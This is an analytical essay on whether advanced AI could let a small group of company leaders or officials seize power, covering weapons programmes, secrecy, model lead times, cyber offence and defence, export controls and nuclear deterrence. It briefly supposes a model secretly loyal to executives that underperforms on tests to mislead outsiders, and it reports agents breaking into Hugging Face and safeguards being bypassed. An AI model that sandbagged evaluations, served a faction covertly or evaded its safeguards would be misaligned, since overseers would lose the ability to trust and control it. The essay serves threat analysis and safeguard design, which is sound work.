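A biology experiment directly tested whether AI's knowledge carries over into physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), which was not a significant difference. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a different result for purely digital tasks, on which another 2026 study found novices with AI to be 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

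This contrast fits the distinction between thinking and making, but it is weak evidence. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models that are now well over a year old, and its participants were beginners, whereas a company or an official could employ experts. The evidence that AI is superhuman at weapons development is therefore much weaker than the evidence about hacking, where AI has repeatedly produced the finished product, a working exploit.

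### Three programmes compared

The Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945, about three years after the army took control of the project in 1942. It cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Over 90 per cent of that went on building factories and producing nuclear material. If AI had replaced every scientist who designed the bomb, the project would still have needed nearly all of the money and most of its 130,000 workers.

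Lockheed began full development of the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, in 1978, and the US Air Force had it in service by October 1983. The programme employed thousands of people and cost about $6.6 billion for 59 production aircraft. It took less than half as long as the average major programme today, which suggests that much of the usual delay is avoidable.

Ukraine's war produced a different kind of weapons industry, one that relies heavily on first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video feed. Denain and Rivière report that production began in small workshops, without traditional factories, and rose to more than 2 million drones a year. That is about 5,500 a day, which would cost less than $3 million at a typical price of $500 each.

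| | Manhattan Project | F-117 | First-person-view drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 130,000 at its peak | Thousands | Many thousands, in scattered workshops |
| Cost | About $2 billion in 1940s dollars | About $6.6 billion, mostly in 1980s dollars | Roughly $1 billion a year |
| Output | A few bombs by August 1945 | 59 production aircraft | Over 2 million a year |
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public, but not from Soviet spies | Officially secret until 1988, though widely rumoured | Existence and production are public |

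Ukraine's drones are the most encouraging precedent for a private builder, since a large company could afford the hardware many times over. But Ukraine makes them openly, with government money and many imported parts. Its soldiers quickly report which designs survive Russian jamming and workshops revise the designs, whereas a secret builder has no battlefield to learn from. Most of these drones also need a trained pilot, so a group without willing pilots would need software good enough to fly them all. Drones on this scale inflicted very heavy losses on large Russian advances, but they had not defeated Russia's army by the end of 2025.

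The two American programmes suggest that a government can keep what a weapon does secret for years, but has more trouble hiding that it exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers about nuclear fission, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. F-117 pilots flew at night from a remote base in Nevada, yet by 1986 shops were selling a model kit of the secret stealth fighter, although the kit had the wrong shape. Both programmes also had the backing of a government that could close off land, classify documents and prosecute people who talked.

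### What would give a builder away

Automation would remove many of the people who might expose the plot. Suppose everyone who knows enough to expose a project has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in any given year (an invented figure), independently of the others. If 1,000 people know enough, the chance that at least one of them talks is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent a year.

With ten people, it is about 1 per cent. Forethought is right that replacing staff with machines would make secrecy much easier.

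Outsiders such as builders, suppliers, electricity companies, tax inspectors and neighbours would still see parts of the project. If 200 of them each had the same one in 1,000 chance of working out what was happening and reporting it, the risk would be back up to about 18 per cent a year. Satellites can photograph new buildings and test sites, and accidents attract attention. When an F-117 crashed in a California forest in 1986, the Air Force closed off the area, and reporters could tell from this that the aircraft was important.

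How much attention a builder attracts depends on what it is making. A private force of 50,000 humanoid robots would be about three times the number made worldwide in 2025, which Denain and Rivière put at about 16,000. Each robot needs about ten high-precision gearboxes of two main kinds, so the force would take roughly a tenth of the world's annual output of each kind. The gearbox makers would almost certainly notice an order of that size. The factory might attract less attention, because by Denain and Rivière's estimate of output per square foot, it would cover about 560,000 square feet, a tenth of the size of a very large car plant.

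An order for 20,000 drones would be much less conspicuous, since manufacturers made about 16 million in 2025. Arming them would be harder to conceal, because states license explosives and weapons. Testing thousands of them in flight together would also be harder to conceal. A builder could skip the tests, but would then rely on an untested force on the day of the coup.

In Forethought's company scenario, inspectors looking for a hidden arsenal would find nothing, because the company makes no weapons until the last moment. Forethought therefore recommends that governments oversee factories according to what they could produce, whatever their owners intend. A plant that makes general-purpose robots and could quickly switch to weapons would need safeguards from the beginning. This seems sensible, but many ordinary factories could make something dangerous, so inspectors would need to estimate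 how quickly a plant could switch and how large a force it could produce before anyone intervened.

A government may also see the signs and fail to act in time. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to overthrow the state, had trained scientists, thousands of followers and plenty of money. It tried to mass-produce assault rifles but had finished hardly any by 1995. Neighbours complained of fumes from one of its compounds, and in January of that year a national newspaper reported that investigators had found suspicious chemical traces nearby. Police were still preparing a large raid in March when cult members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people.

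States can prepare drone attacks in secret. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country. By Ukraine's account, the operation took more than 18 months to prepare, and Russian intelligence failed to stop it. Few private groups can match the skills and resources of an intelligence service at war, but almost any company could buy 117 drones. The attack destroyed valuable bombers but left the Russian government and army in place.

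### Company leaders and officials

The leaders of a dominant AI company could build the industrial base legally and faster than anyone else. With enough revenue, they could buy factories instead of building them. But they lack a lawful reason to own an army. Becoming a military supplier could give them one, but then officers would inspect and test the weapons.

Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. One reason he gave is that weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains and who tend to be committed to the law. The other is that armies buy from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and an AI company far ahead of its rivals could act without them.

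He also pointed out that one general AI model probably would not control every weapon directly. A modern force might involve hundreds of specialised AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and such a company might find it too hard to secretly keep control of them all, especially if military contractors were reviewing the designs. A company that built a simpler force of its own would avoid the reviewers, but it would still have to get its machines to work together.

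Government officials can hide more of this work than private groups can. In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman began asking about the Manhattan Project's expensive plants. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did. Truman learned the project's purpose only after he became president in April 1945. An official today could place work in a classified programme that few legislators hear about, and could use government test ranges and established weapons makers. In Forethought's example, a head of state uses military procurement to equip a personal guard. This would not require a secret factory, because the weapons would be officially recorded and only the plan for using them would be secret.

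But procurement would still involve the contractors, testers, accountants and officers whom AI was supposed to replace, and most of them would be loyal to the state. Stimson had the president's approval when he kept the bomb secret from a senator, whereas a plotter would also have to deceive colleagues. That may be less difficult than it sounds, since most workers on the Manhattan Project helped build the bomb without knowing what they were making.

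Officials therefore seem better placed to build a force in secret, while company leaders seem better placed to build one quickly. Outsiders have neither an industrial base nor a cover story, and superhuman weapons design would do little to help them get either.

### Killing many people and holding a country

Aum Shinrikyo killed people but never came close to governing anyone. A small laboratory and a few specialists might be enough to build a weapon that can cause mass death, but arresting ministers and guarding government buildings takes people. The group would use the weapon politically as a threat, and it would still need someone to carry out its orders after the government gave in.

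A force that can hold a country has to be numerous and remain in place for weeks or months. It must tell rebellious officers from civilians, accept surrenders and keep itself supplied. If a small drone can fly for half an hour and then needs an hour to recharge, the group needs three drones to keep one in the air. Watching 10,000 places around the clock would take 30,000 drones, along with charging stations that opponents could attack. Larger machines can run for longer but are more expensive and easier to find.

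The biology trial bears on whether AI could help people cause mass harm, but even a dramatic result would have been little evidence of whether they could police a capital. Drone production, robot output and DARPA's test flights are more relevant to holding territory. They suggest that the machines are becoming cheap but that software able to run a whole occupation without people remains unproven.

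In Forethought's company scenario, the drones might need only minutes to neutralise the country's leaders. Most of the army would still be in its barracks, deciding what to do, and the drones would then have to patrol the capital for as long as anyone was willing to resist.

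## Exclusive access and how long a lead lasts

The argument's second premise requires a small group to have exclusive access to a capability. Whether the group has such access depends on whom it is ahead of, by how much, and for how long.

A company's AI could be far ahead of anything its own country's armed forces have but only weeks ahead of its closest competitor's, and that competitor might lend the army its model in an emergency. How long the lead must last depends on the plan. Preparing a cyberattack might take weeks, whereas a new factory takes at least six to nine months, so a half-year lead could be long enough for a cyberattack but too short for a secret build-up of weapons. A company that keeps improving its AI may stay ahead for years, but each capability remains exclusive only until others reach it.

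It also matters who inside the leading organisation can use the AI. Even when one developer is ahead of the rest, hundreds of its researchers may work with the best model every day, and some might notice what a colleague was asking it to do. A plot is much less likely to be discovered if only a few executives or officials have access.

### Why leads might grow

Forethought expects AI capability to concentrate in fewer developers, and in fewer people within each developer. Training costs are rising so fast that only the largest projects may be able to afford them. The first developer to automate AI research might pull away from the others, and a government might merge several projects into one to keep AI from terrorists and rival states. The leader could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

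Most employees at an AI developer would probably lose access to the most dangerous capabilities, while chief executives could exempt themselves from the restrictions. Researchers need the best models today to do their work, but they won't once AI does the research. Senior figures also influence who gets computing power and could direct more of it to their own projects. If a model were secretly loyal to them, they could tell it to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

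The argument that access will be concentrated inside developers seems the stronger of the two, because ordinary caution gives them more reason to limit who can use a model the more dangerous it is. It is easier to check whether the gaps between developers are widening, at least for the models they release.

### How far behind the open models are

The clearest measurements compare open-weight models with *closed* ones, which people can use only through the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Zhipu AI in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months,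 compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The seven-month figure is less certain. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and a model can get stuck in a network because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

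Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the next version, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI uses different tests from AISI, so this does not show that the gap has widened again. On at least one measure, GLM-5.3 was close to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had declined to release widely in April. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

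So far, the public has kept up better than Forethought's argument implies. But these comparisons cover only released models. Developers use new models internally for months before release, and no outsider has measured how far ahead the internal models are. A criminal gang with the best open model is about half a year behind what AI companies sell, and further behind what the companies' executives can use.

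### What a six-month lead is worth

Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead can complete tasks

2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

times as long as its followers can, at the same rate of success. If progress sped up so much that the length doubled every month, the same six months would be worth a factor of 64 (2⁶). Forethought's worry about short delays depends on that sort of acceleration.

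The military advantage from a 2.4-fold lead depends on how hard the important flaws are to find, so it isn't proportional to the lead. Suppose the attackers' AI can complete tasks that take an expert 24 hours, and the defenders' AI can complete tasks that take about 10. If an expert would need 5 hours to find the most important flaw in a military network, the defenders can find it too, and may already have repaired it. If an expert would need 40 hours, both sides will probably miss it. The lead is decisive only if finding the flaw would take an expert between 10 and 24 hours. An attacker with a small lead might therefore find a flaw that gives access to the whole network even if one with a large lead would find none.

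AISI's tasks also leave out stealth, physical access and turning a break-in into a military effect. The follower may have other advantages, such as more computing power or a cheaper model. AISI put the cost of a long attempt on its simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, so one attempt with Opus costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek. More attempts help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this network than a closed model seven months older.

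### What defenders gain

AI that finds software flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers, which is why Anthropic gave some organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Writing about five months after the project began, they also report that comparable models had reached malicious actors. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but their estimate of the head start is consistent with those of AISI and Epoch AI.

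OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. In early September it said it would soon release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic divides access by selling the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable 5, runs alongside *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that gets past them will usually unlock only routine work. The other version, Mythos 5, has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

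Restrictions of this kind can leave defenders outside the programme without help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It therefore had to use the openly available GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A head start also protects a system only once someone installs the repairs. In the seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, open-source maintainers are known to have repaired only about 90 a month of the flaws the company reported to them. At that pace, the rest would take about four more years. A lead of four to seven months is short by comparison, though the pace may well improve and maintainers presumably repair the worst flaws first.

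### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Publishing a fix can help attackers. Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before users receive it in an update, and the time between the two is called the *patch gap*. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built web pages that, once loaded, could read files on a visitor's computer without a click. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

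The experiment imitated an unsophisticated hacker, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, much of it on preparation. To attack the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as a published fix. Mozilla repaired that flaw after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. The same method failed against Google Chrome on a similar budget. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

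Those who fear that AI helps attackers point out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Attackers can also exploit a flaw immediately, before defenders have checked that a repair doesn't break anything. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a similar warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that nobody can restrict these capabilities to trusted users any longer.

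Defenders also have advantages. They have the source code, they can watch their own networks, and a single repair protects every machine that installs it. A well-maintained program may run out of flaws that a given generation of AI can find, as the experience with curl suggests. There is no clear sign so far of the feared wave of attacks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, says that by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does so only slightly, because a month is a short time and a careful attacker would not reveal which model it had used.

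Both sides may be right about different periods and different software. Attackers probably gain at first, while old flaws remain unfixed, and defenders gain later in well-maintained software. Military equipment that engineers can update only once a year may stay vulnerable for a long time.

The debate over whether AI favours attack or defence is mostly about what happens when both sides have similar AI. If only the attackers have the newest model, the defenders can't search for the flaws that only this model can find, so even a technology that favours defence overall could favour the attackers while their lead lasts. Wide access to a capability therefore makes a coup by a few people harder, though it also puts hospitals and water companies at greater risk in the short run.

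### The export directive

Until June 2026, American developers mostly decided who could use their models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

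The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the method exposed no capability unique to its strongest ones. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

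Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order surprised lawyers. The department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export, and it had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. On the day the government relaxed the order, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request and with their names disclosed to officials.

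The government did not publish the order or explain it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

This episode would give executives plotting a coup little comfort, because if a government suspects their company, it can cut off the company's customers, and much of its income, within hours. But the order was about foreigners and, as Mayer Brown describes it, did not clearly stop Americans inside Anthropic from using the models. Defenders who had relied on Mythos 5 lost access for two weeks, while the people best placed to misuse it may still have had it. To stop a coup by company insiders, a government would need to control what happens inside the data centre.

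### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had been in conflict with the Pentagon since early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

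In late August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon broke the law by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. According to Fortune (2026), she wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". At the time, observers expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation in another court.

Anthropic's refusal is the kind of check on officials that, according to the claim about AI, will disappear. The company declined to provide two things that would be very useful to a president planning a coup, and a court protected it from retaliation. But the Pentagon could buy from a less demanding company. A supplier that can tell the armed forces what they may do with its AI also has considerable power over them, which would be alarming in the hands of someone who wanted to rule.

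The government also kept its access to the technology during the dispute, when red teams reportedly used Mythos to test classified networks. So Anthropic's leaders did not have exclusive access in 2026, because the state they would have had to overpower had access too.

### The cryptography findings

The closest thing to exclusive knowledge of a powerful capability became public in December. It concerned *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Armies rely on cryptography to confirm that an order is genuine.

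In July, researchers using Mythos Preview weakened a proposed signature scheme and improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

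*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking with the government since the summer. They told the NSA that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. By this account, the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and it was unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

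The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and withheld their methods, but their statement announced no pause. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that on 2 December the NSA had urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately, and that eight large technology companies backed the call.

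For several months, some people at two or three companies and in the government knew about weaknesses in systems that everyone else was still relying on. If only one company had found them and kept quiet, its leaders might have had a long head start over the state. But two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that the leading developers were too close together for either to count on being the only one to find them. Both told the government promptly, but they did so by choice. The episode also shows that a fairly large number of people can keep such an important discovery secret for months.

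The lead will also take time to disappear. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations will take longer. The switch was already under way, so the timing could have been worse. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, provided that it doesn't break the new ones too.

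VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, it is harder for company leaders to hide a dangerous capability than Forethought feared in 2025. But the few officials who run this secret process may now know more about the strongest models than legislators, courts or other developers do.

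### Ways to prevent exclusive control

The most direct remedy is shared access. Forethought recommends that developers give several independent parties access to their AI capabilities and information about how they use their computing power. The parties might include a legislature's own experts, outside auditors and more than one government agency. If a president's staff used AI to look for holes in the army's networks, someone outside the president's control could use it to look for the same holes.

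Each additional user might misuse the model, sell it or let a spy steal it. Open release gives everyone access, which makes exclusivity nearly impossible, but the developer can't undo it. AISI points out that users can remove an open model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Giving access to a few dozen accountable institutions seems a better compromise, as long as neither the company nor the president alone chooses them. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners itself and gave them access to find software flaws, not to monitor Anthropic.

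*Early hardening* means letting defenders use a new model to repair critical systems before anyone else gets it. Glasswing takes this approach, which would protect military networks even if a model later leaked. Early hardening delays useful products and requires a great deal of skilled labour. It also does little against a company's own leaders, who may already be using the next model while defenders are still repairing the flaws found with the last one. Hardening would help against insiders only if it began when a developer first used a model internally.

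Armed forces could also buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company could disable or command most of their machines. Forethought recommends this, along with a rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Separate systems cost more and are hard to make work together, so engineers may be tempted to add shared components that could make them all fail at once. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic suggests that having many suppliers also makes it easier for officials to replace one that refuses an improper request. Protecting against company leaders in this way may therefore weaken a check on presidents.

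*Joint authorisation* would require people from different institutions to approve any use of the most dangerous capabilities, much as the United States requires at least two people to be present when anyone handles a nuclear weapon. If a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of persuading or deceiving any one approver, the chance of getting past three independent approvers is 0.1 per cent (0.1³). But if each approver also has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing in a real emergency, a legitimate request fails about 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). These figures are invented, but adding approvers does make legitimate requests more likely to fail, and a military under cyberattack might not accept that risk.

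The protection is also much weaker if one leader appoints all three approvers, or if a few engineers can bypass the software that counts their votes. Forethought therefore wants developers' security to hold even against their own senior executives. It concedes that a powerful leader could dismantle many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but expects this to be harder if no one person can remove them. This is a reason to set up such rules while the leading developers are still close in capability and none has much to lose by agreeing.

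## What the capabilities would do to the balance between states

The *military balance* between two states is what each side expects to happen if they fight. Tanks and warheads matter to the balance because they affect that expectation. A capability can therefore change the balance without anyone using it, provided both sides know about it.

A simple model from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how a military advantage can win a state concessions without a war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The leading state would win a war with probability *p*. It will accept any settlement that gives it at least *p* − 0.1 of the territory, and its rival will concede up to *p* + 0.1. If *p* is 0.5, they can agree on any share between 0.4 and 0.6. If AI raises *p* to 0.8, the range becomes 0.7 to 0.9,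 and the leading state gains about 0.3 without fighting.

Suppose the leader keeps its new capability secret. The rival still thinks *p* is 0.5 and will concede at most 0.6, but the leader won't accept less than 0.7. They may go to war even though a deal would have been better for both. The leader could avoid this by revealing the capability, but if it is a hacking method, the rival could then repair the flaw and the method would stop working. Secret exploits are therefore less useful in bargaining than weapons that a rival can see but can't easily counter.

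### When a few people hold the advantage

Fearon's model treats each state as a single decision-maker. If a small group controls the leading state's best AI, the government has a higher chance of winning a war only when the group cooperates. Suppose the government would win with probability 0.8 with the group's help and 0.5 without it. A rival that thinks the group is equally likely to help or not would put the government's chance of winning at 0.65.

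Both governments would have reason to compete for the group's loyalty. Either could gain by paying or threatening its members, and a few people are much easier to bribe, arrest or kill than an army. The group's own government would also find it hard to promise restraint, because it couldn't guarantee what the group would do.

Foreign rivalry could also help plotters at home. Executives and officials who want secrecy, or sole access to the strongest models, can argue that their country would otherwise risk falling behind another. Plotters who use this argument will be harder to spot because some of the people making it will be sincere.

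### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to do far more than improve a state's bargaining position. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares superintelligence with the technology that the American-led coalition used against Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years.

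Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years of progress at the old pace, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead over Iraq. By the same arithmetic, the half-year gaps that AISI and Epoch AI measured between open and closed models would equal about five years. If AI improves itself quickly enough, he thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, because the first superintelligent systems might hack older militaries and shut them down.

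*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) illustrates what such speed would do to military planning with a thought experiment, not a forecast. In it, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The example shows how a weapon could become obsolete before it enters service.

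The research organisation RAND takes the possibility seriously without predicting it. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described what might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide variety of mental tasks. The testimony draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, and one of their five problems is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. The enemy would still have its missiles, so even this weapon would not give the complete dominance that Aschenbrenner describes.

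### Why a lead may not win a war

The Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner less than the casualty figures suggest. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. They destroyed about a fifth of Iraq's troops, tanks and armoured carriers, and its divisions shrank by 40 per cent. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's technology was so deadly because badly trained Iraqi troops made mistakes it could exploit. US Marines in older tanks also advanced with very few losses.

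The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and it left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. The war is good evidence that technology can help one large army destroy another, but not that a few people with better technology could take over a country.

Mitre argues that, historically, the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first. He cites Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which includes the aircraft carrier as a case. Britain pioneered the carrier, but the United States and Japan did more to work out how to fight with it, which required training pilots, reorganising fleets and promoting officers who understood aircraft. RAND (2026) therefore treats developing AGI and gaining military power from AI as separate races, so a country could win one and lose the other.

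Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, who often called adoption of AI the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" are more sceptical. They expect AI to take over much of the work people do, but not to produce weapons that let one state prevail over all others.

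Some uses of AI need much less reorganisation than aircraft carriers did. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that a state could use better AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, and that its rivals might not notice. Hacking could also need little reorganisation once attackers know their targets. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reason to doubt sudden dominance through drones or missile defences than through software.

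A state that takes ten years to absorb AI will gain little over foreign rivals, and its army will be an easier target in a coup by a group that can use the technology immediately. The group would not need to retrain generals, but it would lack their experience, and its machines might never have been used in combat.

### Nuclear weapons and the second strike

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that AI would let one state dominate the rest. A state has a *second strike* if it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. As long as enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage, attacking it first would be suicidal.

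Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that this limits what even a far richer state can demand. The economies of the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can do little to make it give up anything it cares enough about.

AI might weaken a second strike by finding hidden launchers, by disrupting the command systems that order retaliation, or by intercepting missiles in flight.

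### Finding hidden launchers

Missile submarines are usually the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They have a vast area to hide in, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might detect them by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that sense a steel hull's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes. As a partial precedent, the US Navy was at times fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, though those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea.

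Pimpale (2026) thinks in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a state with a large AI lead could find submarines much more effectively. It could build large networks of satellites, some using radar to detect wakes and others using lasers to detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. But Pimpale acknowledges that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

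Winter-Levy doubts that such drones could cover enough of the ocean, because most have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Defenders could also jam sensors or mislead them with recordings of submarines. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. That forecast would be less reassuring if those 20 years brought two centuries of progress in sensing, the pace that Pruet and colleagues imagine.

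Launchers on land look more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, and there are plenty of photographs for training AI to recognise them. An attacker who knows only roughly where a truck is has to bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, so narrowing down the location reduces the number of warheads needed. The defender can take countermeasures without AI as good as the attacker's. Nets over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks are all cheap. The defender can also move launchers under cloud, but radar satellites can see through it.

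### Disrupting command systems

The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including airborne command posts and satellites that detect launches. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disrupt such a system. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2017 that a flaw discovered in the 1990s might have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines. Much of the system is old and has few connections to other networks, which helps protect it, but modernisation is likely to add connections and commercial software.

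Winter-Levy gave his interview shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model has reportedly found flaws in classified American networks, which makes hacking a more serious threat than it seemed then. But an attacker would still have to disable an entire arsenal, and could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery.

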